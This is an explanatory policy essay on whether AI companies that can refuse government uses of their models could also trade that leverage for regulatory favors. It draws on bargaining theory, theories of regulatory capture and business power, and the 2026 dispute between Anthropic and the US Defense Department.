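# How AI companies use their leverage over governments to win regulatory favors

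## The companies, the governments and the favors at stake

Governments use AI models trained by a small number of companies for work ranging from office paperwork to military operations. Early in 2026 one of those companies, Anthropic, refused to lift two limits on what the US Defense Department could do with its model Claude. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a paper on open-weight models and national control of AI, treats that dispute as a question of whether a private company has the authority to withhold a service from the state for uses that the state considers lawful. A company that can refuse a defense ministry might also be able to bargain with a government, agreeing to a request in return for favors such as a weaker safety rule or a faster connection to the power grid.

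### The companies

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (the company Elon Musk founded). SB 53, California's 2025 law on the safety of these models, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a broadly adaptable model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including Meta and Microsoft.

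Few companies develop frontier models, mainly because of the cost. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) pointed out that training a leading model is very expensive but serving each additional customer costs little, so a producer's average cost falls as it grows. Data, computing power and skilled staff are also scarce. They expected the top of the market to tend toward natural monopoly and the market for less advanced models to stay fiercely competitive. No monopoly has emerged so far, and in 2025 the Defense Department made awards to four frontier developers. Still, a government has few suppliers to choose from if it needs the very best model, and many if a somewhat weaker one will do.

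Chip makers and cloud providers also have leverage over governments, but from other sources. Nvidia makes processors that most developers need, whichever model a government prefers. Amazon and Microsoft own data centers and hold their customers' data, which is slow and expensive to move. A frontier developer's leverage comes from the model itself. This difference mattered in 2026, when export controls were applied to some of Anthropic's models. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), businesses that used those models through the major cloud platforms all lost access at the same time, because the model's supplier, not the platforms, had to comply.

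Ownership ties these groups of companies together. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business and trains frontier models. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI, and Google's parent Alphabet as an investor in Anthropic. A favor to a developer can therefore enrich a cloud company, and some of a developer's political influence may come from its investors.

Governments differ in how easily they could do without any one developer. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Almost every other state buys access from abroad, and so depends on the commercial decisions of foreign companies and the regulatory decisions of foreign governments. A US agency that falls out with one American developer can usually try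 another, and the US government has legal power over all of them. A smaller country has fewer alternatives and less legal power over the developers.

### The terms of a bargain

Leverage is the ability to get a concession because the other side would lose something by going without you. Suppose only one local garage can service a school district's buses, and the next one that can is sixty miles away. Each side's outside option is what it can do if they reach no deal. The district can send its buses to the distant garage, and the local garage's owner can spend her time on private customers.

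The local garage's indispensability is the difference between its value to the district and that of the best substitute the district could get in time. If the local service is worth $100,000 a year to the district and a distant one $70,000, the gap is $30,000, and the district would be foolish to concede more than that to keep the local garage. The gap depends on how much time the district has to find a substitute. With a year's notice it might train its own mechanic, but a week before school starts it might have no substitute at all. The same holds for a government that relies on one company's model.

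Suppose the owner wants to build an extension. If she refuses to renew the bus contract until she has a building permit, she is using linkage, which means making cooperation on one matter depend on a concession on another. If she warns that she will move to the next town if the council adopts a noise rule, she is making an exit threat. An AI company makes an exit threat when it warns that it will leave a place that adopts a rule, or will not launch or invest there. Regulatory capture is the process by which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they govern. It is slower and needs no threat. The town's inspector knows little about garages, so he asks the owner for advice and copies her drafts, and after some years the inspection rules favor her. Vipra and Korinek counted growing regulatory capture among the dangers of a concentrated market in AI models.

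Much of ordinary politics falls outside these definitions. A company can win a favor with a sound argument or a campaign donation even if the government doesn't need its product. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025), for instance, ties President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws to the millions of dollars the AI industry had put into campaigns and political action committees. If that account is right, the order is evidence of the power of money, and the industry could have bought it even if every model were easy to replace.

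In the example, the school district signs the bus contract, but the town issues building permits. The district therefore cannot approve the owner's extension, however badly it needs its buses repaired.

### Who holds power over AI

Both Congress and the states can regulate AI in the United States, but so far the states have done most of it. All fifty introduced AI bills in 2025 and 38 enacted some, while the federal government still had no significant AI legislation in March 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, so Congress can override state rules by statute, which is called preemption. Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the president cannot do this by executive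 order. A federal agency can do it by regulation, but only where Congress has given it the authority. In the December order, the president directed the Federal Communications Commission to look into a preemptive disclosure standard, but Bullock doubts that the commission has any such authority over AI. Courts can also strike down a state law for burdening interstate commerce, but since a 2023 Supreme Court decision they generally do so only if the state set out to favor its own businesses over outsiders.

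The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, applies directly in all 27 member countries. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the rest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California makes developers publish information about their models, while similar duties in the EU require them to give it to regulators. The Commission has to propose any amendment that would loosen the Act, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, have to agree to it. Member countries control their own defense, and the Act exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes. A defense ministry in Paris or Berlin could therefore depend heavily on an American model, but all it could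 offer the model's maker on the AI Act is its government's vote in the Council.

### Five kinds of favor

A regulatory favor is a government decision that benefits a company. Frontier developers have said openly which ones they would like. In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned AI strategy, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, compiled what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others sent in. Answering a public consultation takes no leverage, so the submissions show only what the companies wanted.

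**Preemption.** Only Congress can grant full preemption of state AI laws. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and OpenAI also asked for preemption while offering to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. A company's gain depends on the federal rule that replaces the state ones. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed a century of earlier technologies, from air travel to genetically modified food, and found that Congress has seldom overridden state law without replacing it with federal rules. They add that the Supreme Court does not let Congress simply forbid states to legislate in a field; a federal scheme has to regulate private conduct there.

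A 2026 House draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state rules aimed at model development for three years but let states regulate how people sell and use AI products, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would put a duty of care on developers and let the federal government stop a release. A developer that got the Senate version would trade many possible regulators for a single stronger one, and might not consider that a favor.

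**Lighter safety rules.** A company that wants weaker safety rules can ask Congress, a state legislature, a governor with a veto, or the agency that fills in the details. California's SB 53 is an example of the rules at stake. It requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

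To meet opponents' concerns, legislators dropped an earlier version's requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. Legislatures trim bills for many reasons, so the change by itself is weak evidence that anyone had leverage. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had repealed its AI act altogether by July 2026. When Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote, Colorado was the only state to have put broad duties on AI developers.

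Congress could move the other way. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). After Democrats won both chambers in November, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a candidate for majority leader, called for mandatory independent evaluations and for making developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

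A procurement office inside a department or agency awards **contracts**, using money that Congress has appropriated. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made the 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which had a ceiling of $200 million, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). Such an office can negotiate price, duration and use limits, which are terms that forbid a customer to use a model in certain ways, but it cannot change a statute. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI called the government's use of AI "unacceptably low" and proposed waiving or streamlining some compliance requirements for pilot programs. Anthropic wanted an audit of every federal workflow that AI could assist. A contract is a favor that can also give the company leverage, because its model becomes harder to replace once staff build their systems around it.

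Authority over energy and public money is divided among several government bodies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets, state utility commissions set most retail rates, and local governments decide where data centers can be built. Legislatures must approve subsidies and tax breaks. OpenAI proposed special zones with tax incentives, faster permits and partial exemptions from federal environmental review. Anthropic asked for 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027 and warned that developers might otherwise move model training to authoritarian countries. This is close to a threat to leave, but Anthropic presented it as a forecast about the industry and did not say that it would leave itself.

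**Export policy.** The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export rules and issues the licenses. The interests of developers and chip makers diverge most here, because a chip maker generally wants to sell abroad, while a developer may prefer that its foreign rivals not get the chips. Anthropic urged the government to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Google, which rents out computing power worldwide, objected that the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era limit on chip exports to most countries, would burden American cloud companies. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted other controls on advanced chips, as *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) recounts. An administration can change these rules without new legislation, so favorable export rules are relatively quick to grant and easy to reverse.

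Leverage over one body can produce a favor from another only if somebody connects the two. The president can do some of this, because the Defense and Commerce departments both answer to the White House. A developer that the military needs could plausibly hope for help with an export rule. State legislatures answer to no one in Washington, but the White House can still press them. It has pressed Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The December 2025 order also told the Commerce Department to withhold certain broadband grants from states with AI laws it considers onerous. Bullock put the grants at more than $21 billion and thought the threat might work on poorer states even if the courts later ruled against it. Wealthier states such as California, home to most of the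 developers, could afford to give up the money and keep enforcing their laws.

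## Why the power to refuse is also the power to bargain

When a company refuses a government's request, the government must use the best substitute it can get in time. Its loss is the same whether the company objected on moral grounds or was holding out for a tax break. A company with enough leverage to refuse on principle could therefore use the same leverage to extract favors, and there are good reasons to expect that it will. Most of these reasons come from economics and political science written decades before frontier AI developers existed.

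### A bargain in numbers

Suppose a developer's model is worth 100 to a state, in any unit that lets officials compare money with other things they want. The best substitute is worth 40 after the state has paid for it, and serving the state costs the developer 10. The model is worth 60 more to the state than the substitute, so after the developer's costs there is a gain of 50 to share. If they split it equally, the developer receives 35, which covers its costs and leaves it a gain of 25. The state keeps 65, which is 25 more than it would get from the substitute.

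The developer can take its 35 in money, favors or a mixture, such as 20 in cash and a faster grid connection worth 15. In general, it can get (V − S + C) / 2, where V is the model's value to the state, S is the substitute's value and C is the developer's cost. If a rival improves until the substitute is worth 80, the gain shrinks to 10 and the developer gets only 15, although its own model is as good as before.

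Now suppose the substitute is worth 40 again, but the developer insists on a use limit that lowers the model's value to the state from 100 to 80, because officials have to do some tasks another way. The gain falls to 30, and the developer gets 25 instead of 35. By insisting on the limit, it gives up 10 that it could have taken in money or favors, so it has to trade principle against favors. A limit that lowered the model's value by 50 would eliminate the gain and leave the developer with only enough to cover its costs.

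| Value of substitute | Cost of use limit to the state | Gain to share | Developer gets | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 50 | 35 | 25 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| 80 | 20 | None | No deal | 0 |

When the state does better with a rival, the developer cannot get the limit it wants at any price that covers its costs. A company must be somewhat hard to replace to hold to a principle at all, and the harder it is to replace, the more it could ask for in place of that principle.

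The example assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. In economists' standard models, they do so if they are equally patient and equally able to hold out, and a government facing an emergency may be neither. The example also assumes that both sides know all the numbers and make a single deal without thinking about the next one. It assumes that the state negotiates as a single body, can deliver whatever it promises, and doesn't penalize a company for refusing, and that a favor costs the state exactly what it is worth to the developer.

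The last assumption is probably too optimistic about how the public fares. Suppose the developer wants a waiver from a rule. The waiver is worth 30 to the developer but is a loss of only 10 to the department, because most of the harm falls on the public. Adding it to the deal raises the total gain from 50 to 70, so each side now gets 35. The developer receives the waiver, and the department pays it 15 in cash instead of 35. Both sides prefer this to the cash deal.

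### Why industries prefer rules to cash

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler asked why American oil refiners had obtained quotas on imported oil instead of a cash subsidy. He put the quotas' cost to consumers at $5 billion a year or more, and supposed that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. His explanation was that refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer to the business. He concluded that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation, and governments design and operate it mainly for the industries' benefit. Besides subsidies, he expected industries to seek limits on new rivals, measures against substitute products or in support of complementary ones, and help with fixing prices.

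Stigler argued that a democracy grants such requests because each voter loses too little to bother learning about them, while the industry stands to gain a great deal and can offer a political party votes and resources. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. He admitted that his second test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results.

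Stigler claimed too much. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, points out that the United States scrapped many of the rules protecting airlines and truckers in the 1970s and early 1980s, and adopted extensive consumer and environmental regulation that his theory doesn't clearly explain. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of the theory, in which even rules that do good on balance can protect large firms. For example, proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small one.

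An AI developer might profit from a strict safety rule as well as from a lax one. Vipra and Korinek raised this possibility in 2023, after the chief executives of Google and OpenAI asked for more regulation. Ball (2025) counters in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out in recent decades. A developer may support a safety rule because it sincerely wants the rule, because it expects the rule to hurt rivals, or for both reasons, so its support is poor evidence of its motives.

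Stigler also saw that a company can benefit from a favorable law it did not help to get. If one developer gave up money or a use limit to win preemption, its rivals would benefit just as much without giving up anything. A single developer therefore has more reason to use its leverage to get a contract, a grid connection or an export license of its own, and to leave preemption to joint lobbying. Free-riding is less tempting in a field with only a few large companies, and Stigler guessed that concentrated industries could put more resources into campaigns for legislation.

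### Deference without a threat

The industries Stigler described won favors with votes and money, which any well-organized group might have. The political scientist Charles Lindblom described a kind of power that comes from a government's dependence on business. In his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*, as Blokland summarizes it in *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom argued that voters hold governments responsible for jobs, prices and growth, but companies decide whether to invest and hire. A government in a market economy cannot order them to, so it has to offer inducements. An official who understands this gives business a privileged position and, in Lindblom's words, "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so."

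Blokland's own example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a thinly populated state in eastern Germany. Other German states wanted the factory too. Ministers treated Tesla's head, Elon Musk, as an honored guest, and the plans required clearing forest, building access roads and moving a railway station two kilometers. Despite the state's eagerness, environmental tests and public objections delayed the final permit, and the plant, which should have started production in July 2021, opened in March 2022.

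Lindblom took the argument further in a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarizes his point that many reforms bring their own punishment. For example, if a government doubles the minimum wage overnight, companies may cut jobs or move their capital abroad. They don't need to coordinate, because each is acting in its own interest. Politicians who foresee this drop the reform. A company that threatens to leave is only making explicit what these politicians already fear.

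Officials who rely on one developer's model could come to worry about its reaction to new rules, much as they worry about the reaction of investors. Before proposing a rule the developer dislikes, they might wonder how it would affect the next contract, without the developer having to raise the subject. But a slump in investment comes from thousands of separate decisions, while one company decides whether to withdraw a model. The loss could therefore be more sudden, but the public would know whom to blame and officials would have only one supplier to replace.

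Political scientists have come to see governments and companies as dependent on each other. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that individual companies now often have more political influence than the associations that used to represent business as a whole. His work is therefore a better guide to frontier AI developers than studies of whole industries. Acting separately also leaves companies vulnerable, because a government can play them off against one another.

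### Quiet issues and loyal users

Pepper Culpepper's main finding about business power is that the more the public cares about an issue, the less disproportionate influence managers have over its rules (*Business Power and Democratic Politics*, 2012). On issues that most voters ignore, companies rely on lobbying and on the willingness of legislators and reporters to defer to managers' expertise, according to *Quiet politics* (2011), a discussion of his book. American Affairs describes a similar finding about the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. In Mark Smith's study of well over two thousand issues on which the Chamber took a position, it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

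If Culpepper is right, a developer should have the most success seeking favors that sound technical. Few voters follow the order in which data centers join the power grid or how a bill defines "developer", but many would notice if a company demanded immunity from lawsuits in exchange for helping the army.

Developers also have an advantage because officials need their help to understand technical subjects. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, distinguishes two gaps in officials' knowledge. Agencies struggle to hire specialists, and even good specialists cannot see from outside how a company adjusts its systems or weighs one goal against another. Regulators fill these gaps by asking the companies, which tend to recommend rules that match their existing practices. This can happen without corruption; Ball notes that capture often grows out of routine contact. An agency that cannot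 get this advice elsewhere depends on the developer even if it never uses the developer's models.

Dickinson's example is California's consumer privacy law of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot measure, relying partly on wording and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. According to Dickinson, the law had vague definitions and exceptions that suited the industry, and complying burdened small firms more than large ones. It still gave Californians new rights over their data. This fits Culpepper's theory, since the threat of a popular vote forced a law on the industry, which then got much of what it wanted in the details.

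*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) argues that the largest online platforms also owe much of their influence to their users. Amazon raised its annual spending on American lobbying from $2.5 million to about $13 million in five years, but Culpepper and Thelen doubt that lobbying is the main source of its power. They think politicians hold back because they don't want to anger people who use these services every day, not because they worry that Google or Facebook will stop investing. Platforms can also call on their users directly, as Google did in Australia when it faced a law that would make it pay for news, according to Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers rights in California*.

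A popular chatbot might bring its developer the same protection. Within a government, the users are soldiers, analysts and clerks, who could object if a minister tried to take away a tool they relied on for their work. Their loyalty would make switching harder and so make a substitute less valuable. This protection might not last, though. Culpepper and Thelen found that platforms lose it when people begin to think as citizens instead of consumers, for example when they learn how much a company knows about them or that its algorithms might affect an election. People can also switch chatbots more easily than they can leave a marketplace where all the sellers are.

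### Pressure from investors, rivals and secrecy

A company can choose between favors and principles, and there are reasons to think it will lean toward favors.

A use limit costs shareholders money and brings them little direct benefit. In the example they lose 10, while the benefits go to people whom the government might otherwise have watched or attacked. A tax break benefits the shareholders themselves. Some developers adopted unusual structures to restrain the profit motive, but Vipra and Korinek doubted they would do so by much. For instance, OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, but the cap was reportedly as high as a hundred times the original investment. Vipra and Korinek also thought that money from Microsoft and Google might weaken the priority that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to safety.

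Competition can reduce the profit a developer makes if it limits how the state uses its model. Suppose a rival offers to serve the state without any use limit and improves its model until it is worth 70. A developer that dropped its own limit would still make a profit of 10, but one that kept the limit would make nothing, because the state could do equally well with the rival. Vipra and Korinek feared that the same pressure would lead developers to neglect safety research. They also saw a possible benefit in a concentrated market, where a company with a secure lead could take more care. In the example, a developer whose only rival is worth 40 can keep its limit and still earn 15. But a secure lead also gives the developer more to spend on favors, and it does not ensure that the developer will keep the limit.

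Secrecy removes one of the main reasons for a company not to trade its leverage for favors, because employees and customers can punish only the bargains they know about. Governments keep many contract terms confidential and classify some military uses. Lindblom noted that ordinary citizens have no access to the talks between business and government. A company can announce its refusals, which win it admirers, and say nothing about what it accepted in other negotiations.

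### Objections and replies

A demand for favors gives a company leverage only if officials believe the company would walk away without them. In the example, officials know that walking away would mean giving up a profit of 25. If a developer refused to serve the army until it got a building permit, officials would probably expect it to settle within weeks. They have more reason to believe a refusal on moral grounds, because a company that has told its staff it will never help with some task would embarrass itself by giving in. A company may therefore lose some of its power to refuse on principle when it tries to use that power to win favors.

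A developer has milder options than ending the service. It can assign fewer engineers to the work, or delay a custom version or a renewal. Withdrawing a model is also more practical than withdrawing a factory, since the developer usually runs the model on servers it controls or rents and can shut off access. But a company that has contracted to provide two years of service would risk a lawsuit by stopping after one, so its leverage should be greatest just before it signs and again when the contract expires.

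A second difficulty is that the agency that needs the model often doesn't control the favor, just as the school district could not issue the garage's building permit. ProMarket's essay faults Stigler's article for, among other things, treating the state as a single body. When a developer wants something outside a defense department's powers, the department can at most recommend that another agency grant it. If an export license is worth 50 to the developer, and the department's support raises the chance of getting it from 40 percent to 60 percent, that support is worth 10. Leverage over an agency is therefore worth less when the favor is outside that agency's powers.

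Governments sometimes argue for companies' interests at another level of government. Culpepper cites research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan on Ireland, where American technology companies invested and came to depend on favorable taxes. The Irish government, which depended on the investment, argued for their interests in European Union negotiations. Ireland could not write European rules alone, but it could speak and vote for the companies. The arrangement outlasted several changes of government.

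The law discourages the crudest bargains. In the United States it is a crime to corruptly give an official anything of value in return for an official act. Agencies generally have to judge bids by criteria they announced beforehand, and losing bidders can challenge an award. A company that wrote "we will lower our price if you drop the investigation" would give prosecutors and competitors evidence to use against it. It is less clear that bribery law covers a deal that benefits the government but no official personally, though most corporate lawyers would avoid the risk.

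Companies and officials can avoid most of this risk by leaving the exchange unspoken. Stigler thought companies often rewarded legislators with lawful business. He suggested that so many politicians were lawyers because every company needs a lawyer and can hire a congressman's firm, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor. Culpepper likewise calls the Irish arrangement a set of tacit bargains. An AI developer could give a ministry early access to a new model and, some months later, find the ministry sympathetic to its requests for electricity, without either side breaking a law or even making an offer.

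This reply is hard to test because it can explain almost anything. If an unspoken bargain leaves no record, a critic can call any favor to an important developer part of a bargain, and any refusal a negotiating tactic. The claim can be tested only by comparison. If leverage explains the favors, a developer that a government badly needs should win more of them than an equally rich company it could easily replace, and should win fewer once a good substitute appears. If the two companies do equally well, donations or a shared ideology is a better explanation.

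Finally, a reputation for principle may be worth more to a company than a favor. Skilled researchers are scarce, and some will not work for a company that drops its limits under pressure. Some customers, including foreign governments, may trust a developer more after it refuses its own government. If insisting on the limit costs 10 in the example but brings in 15 through recruitment and sales, even a company that cared only about money would insist. If a developer once dropped a limit in exchange for a tax break, officials would assume its next objection was also a bid for a favor.

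This objection is strongest for limits the company has announced publicly, because outsiders can see whether it keeps them. It is much weaker for quiet requests for a license or a change to a draft bill. A reputation for refusing can even help with such requests, because officials who have seen a company walk away once will more readily believe it might do so again.

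## Why some accept powerful AI companies as a check on the state

If AI companies that can refuse a government can also use that power to bargain, people who want them to have it must expect them to ask for favors too. Some think the refusals are worth the favors. Anthropic's defenders seldom discussed favors during its 2026 dispute with the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), but anyone who accepts their arguments has a reason to tolerate some.

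### The case for a supplier that can refuse

The Department of War wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defense, but that today's models were too unreliable to control them.

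He objected to mass surveillance with AI even where it is legal, writing that this is "only because the law has not yet caught up". US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. A contract that allows any lawful use therefore allows more each time the models improve, even if the law stays the same. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who doesn't want companies to set these limits, agrees on this point, writing in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) that the word "lawful" "covers a lot more territory than it used to".

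Legislatures are slow to close such gaps, while a supplier can refuse a request the day it receives one. In a court brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties group ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology called for a lasting solution, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. It would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed the bill in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

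Such refusals could matter more as governments automate. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that soldiers and civil servants are an important check on a president, because they have their own duty to obey the law and may resist abuses of power. A government that replaces them with AI systems could lose that check, and a supplier's limits on how its AI is used might restore part of it.

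Only some of Anthropic's supporters in court defended its limits on how its AI could be used. They included nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI and a group of Catholic theologians, according to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026). Microsoft, a large military contractor, also wrote that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance, as The Decoder reported. Former service secretaries and senior officers objected mainly to Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, which they saw as retribution against a company that had displeased Pentagon leaders. Free-speech groups argued that forcing Anthropic to change what Claude produces would be compelled speech. That argument would equally protect a company whose limits served the public badly.

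The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* joked that the White House had finally found an AI regulation it liked, "requiring AI companies to sell it killer robots". A commentary in Tech Policy Press noted that the Constitution and federal statutes already restrict domestic surveillance, so a company that refuses to help with it "is not inventing a new principle".

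OpenAI signed a deal within hours of Anthropic's refusal, so the department still had a supplier, but the refusal affected what OpenAI agreed to. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic's position, and users began a boycott. Within days OpenAI had announced new wording on domestic surveillance, as Tillipman (2026) recounts in *Military AI Policy by Contract*.

A company also decides for itself which government uses of its AI to refuse. Lima-Strong and Hendrix report that four digital and civil rights groups filed a brief supporting neither side. The groups argued that the military was already using Claude illegally, because it gave people too little time to judge whether the targets Claude selected were lawful. Neither of Anthropic's limits forbade using Claude to propose targets for a human to approve.

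### Whether favors are an acceptable price

Suppose an AI company refuses to help a government abuse its power but also obtains a tax break and a softer safety rule. Its defenders can argue that the next legislature could repeal both, while the harm from some abuses of state power is permanent. Nobody can bring back people killed by a faulty weapon. A government that used AI to find and intimidate its opponents might also win elections it would otherwise have lost, leaving no one able to undo what it had done. On this view, the favors are like an insurance premium, a modest and predictable loss that people accept to avoid a rare disaster.

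This is plausible for favors that expire or that an agency can withdraw, such as a two-year contract or a looser export rule. Preemption is harder to undo. Repealing it requires both chambers to pass a bill and the president to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The companies that benefit would fight to keep it. The airline and trucking rules that Congress scrapped around 1980 had lasted about four decades. A time limit like the three-year one in the House draft would help, though a later Congress could extend it.

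A government can also become dependent on a supplier without passing any law. The Army licenses the Maven Smart System, which analyzes satellite images and drone footage, from the contractor Palantir. Tech Policy Press warns that renting such a system may be convenient but gives the military less reason to develop the equipment and skills to do the work itself. Each renewal then makes the next one harder to refuse.

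Weaker safety rules are only partly reversible, because restoring a rule after an accident does not let a legislature undo the accident. If the reason for tolerating favors to AI companies is to prevent a permanent harm, then favors that make another permanent harm more likely should count against the bargain.

The comparison also assumes that a company prevents abuse by refusing government work. If a rival will do the work, the public bears the harm of the regulatory favors and still suffers the abuse.

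### Who should set the limits

The main objection to this view is that unelected executives should not set limits on an elected government, and the Pentagon has made a version of it. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fortune (2026). But he also said "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, Common Dreams reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told Congress that Anthropic's head was an "ideological lunatic" who should not have sole say over what the military does, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

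If the department wanted neither use, the limits would hardly have restricted it. Its objection makes more sense if it was worried about who would decide doubtful cases, such as whether a search of purchased data counts as mass surveillance. It also had reason to fear that a supplier might switch off a model during an operation. Amodei (2026) answered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions belong to the military and that his limits concerned only broad areas of use. This is only partly reassuring, because somebody still has to decide whether a particular operation falls within a forbidden area.

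Rozenshtein makes the objection without defending the department's conduct. He filed his own brief on Anthropic's side, arguing that Hegseth had exceeded his legal authority. But he writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions. He also asks readers to imagine that xAI refuses to let a president in 2029 use its models to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who admired Anthropic's refusal would dislike xAI's, and would want the president to be free to drop the company. He thinks a company may decline to sell and the government may buy elsewhere, but neither may force the other.

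Amodei accepted most of Rozenshtein's rule, since he acknowledged the department's right to choose other contractors and offered to help it switch. The rule works well when good substitutes exist. But if no other model is good enough, a company that leaves controls what the government can do almost as much as one that stays and keeps a veto.

David Gantt, a law student at Harvard, supports both of Anthropic's limits and calls the supply chain designation a brazen abuse of power, but he concludes that it was not Anthropic's place to set the limits. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) argues that the public can't choose or remove a company's leaders, and that a new chief executive or board could quietly drop the limits. Anthropic had already weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs when it considers a model too dangerous to release. Gantt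 also expected its public share sale, which went ahead in November, to make costly principles harder to keep. A company also can't easily check how soldiers use its model on a classified network.

Gantt's most original point is that private limits can replace public ones. He argues that if the department had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, no legislator would have held a hearing and voters would have learned nothing about the administration's plans. The timing gives this some support. Anthropic says that neither use had ever been part of its military contracts, yet Axios reported in *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) that Senate Democrats started drafting limits on both only after the dispute became public. But the timing also suggests that a public dispute can lead to legislation, so Gantt's argument is stronger against limits that a government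 accepts than against those it fights.

Gantt answers people who say Congress is too dysfunctional to wait for by citing the Church Committee, a 1970s Senate inquiry that exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, but only after the spying had gone on for many years. After another round of domestic surveillance, Congress amended the act in 2008 and gave phone companies that had cooperated immunity from lawsuits, which shows that companies can also win favors by helping a government.

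### Rules made by contract

*Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) notes that commercial contracts very often limit how a customer may use a technology. A buyer who dislikes the limits can go elsewhere. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks such contracts are a poor way to settle questions about surveillance and killing. In what she calls "regulation by contract", an agency and a supplier agree on rules that bind nobody else, without the public deliberation that goes into a statute.

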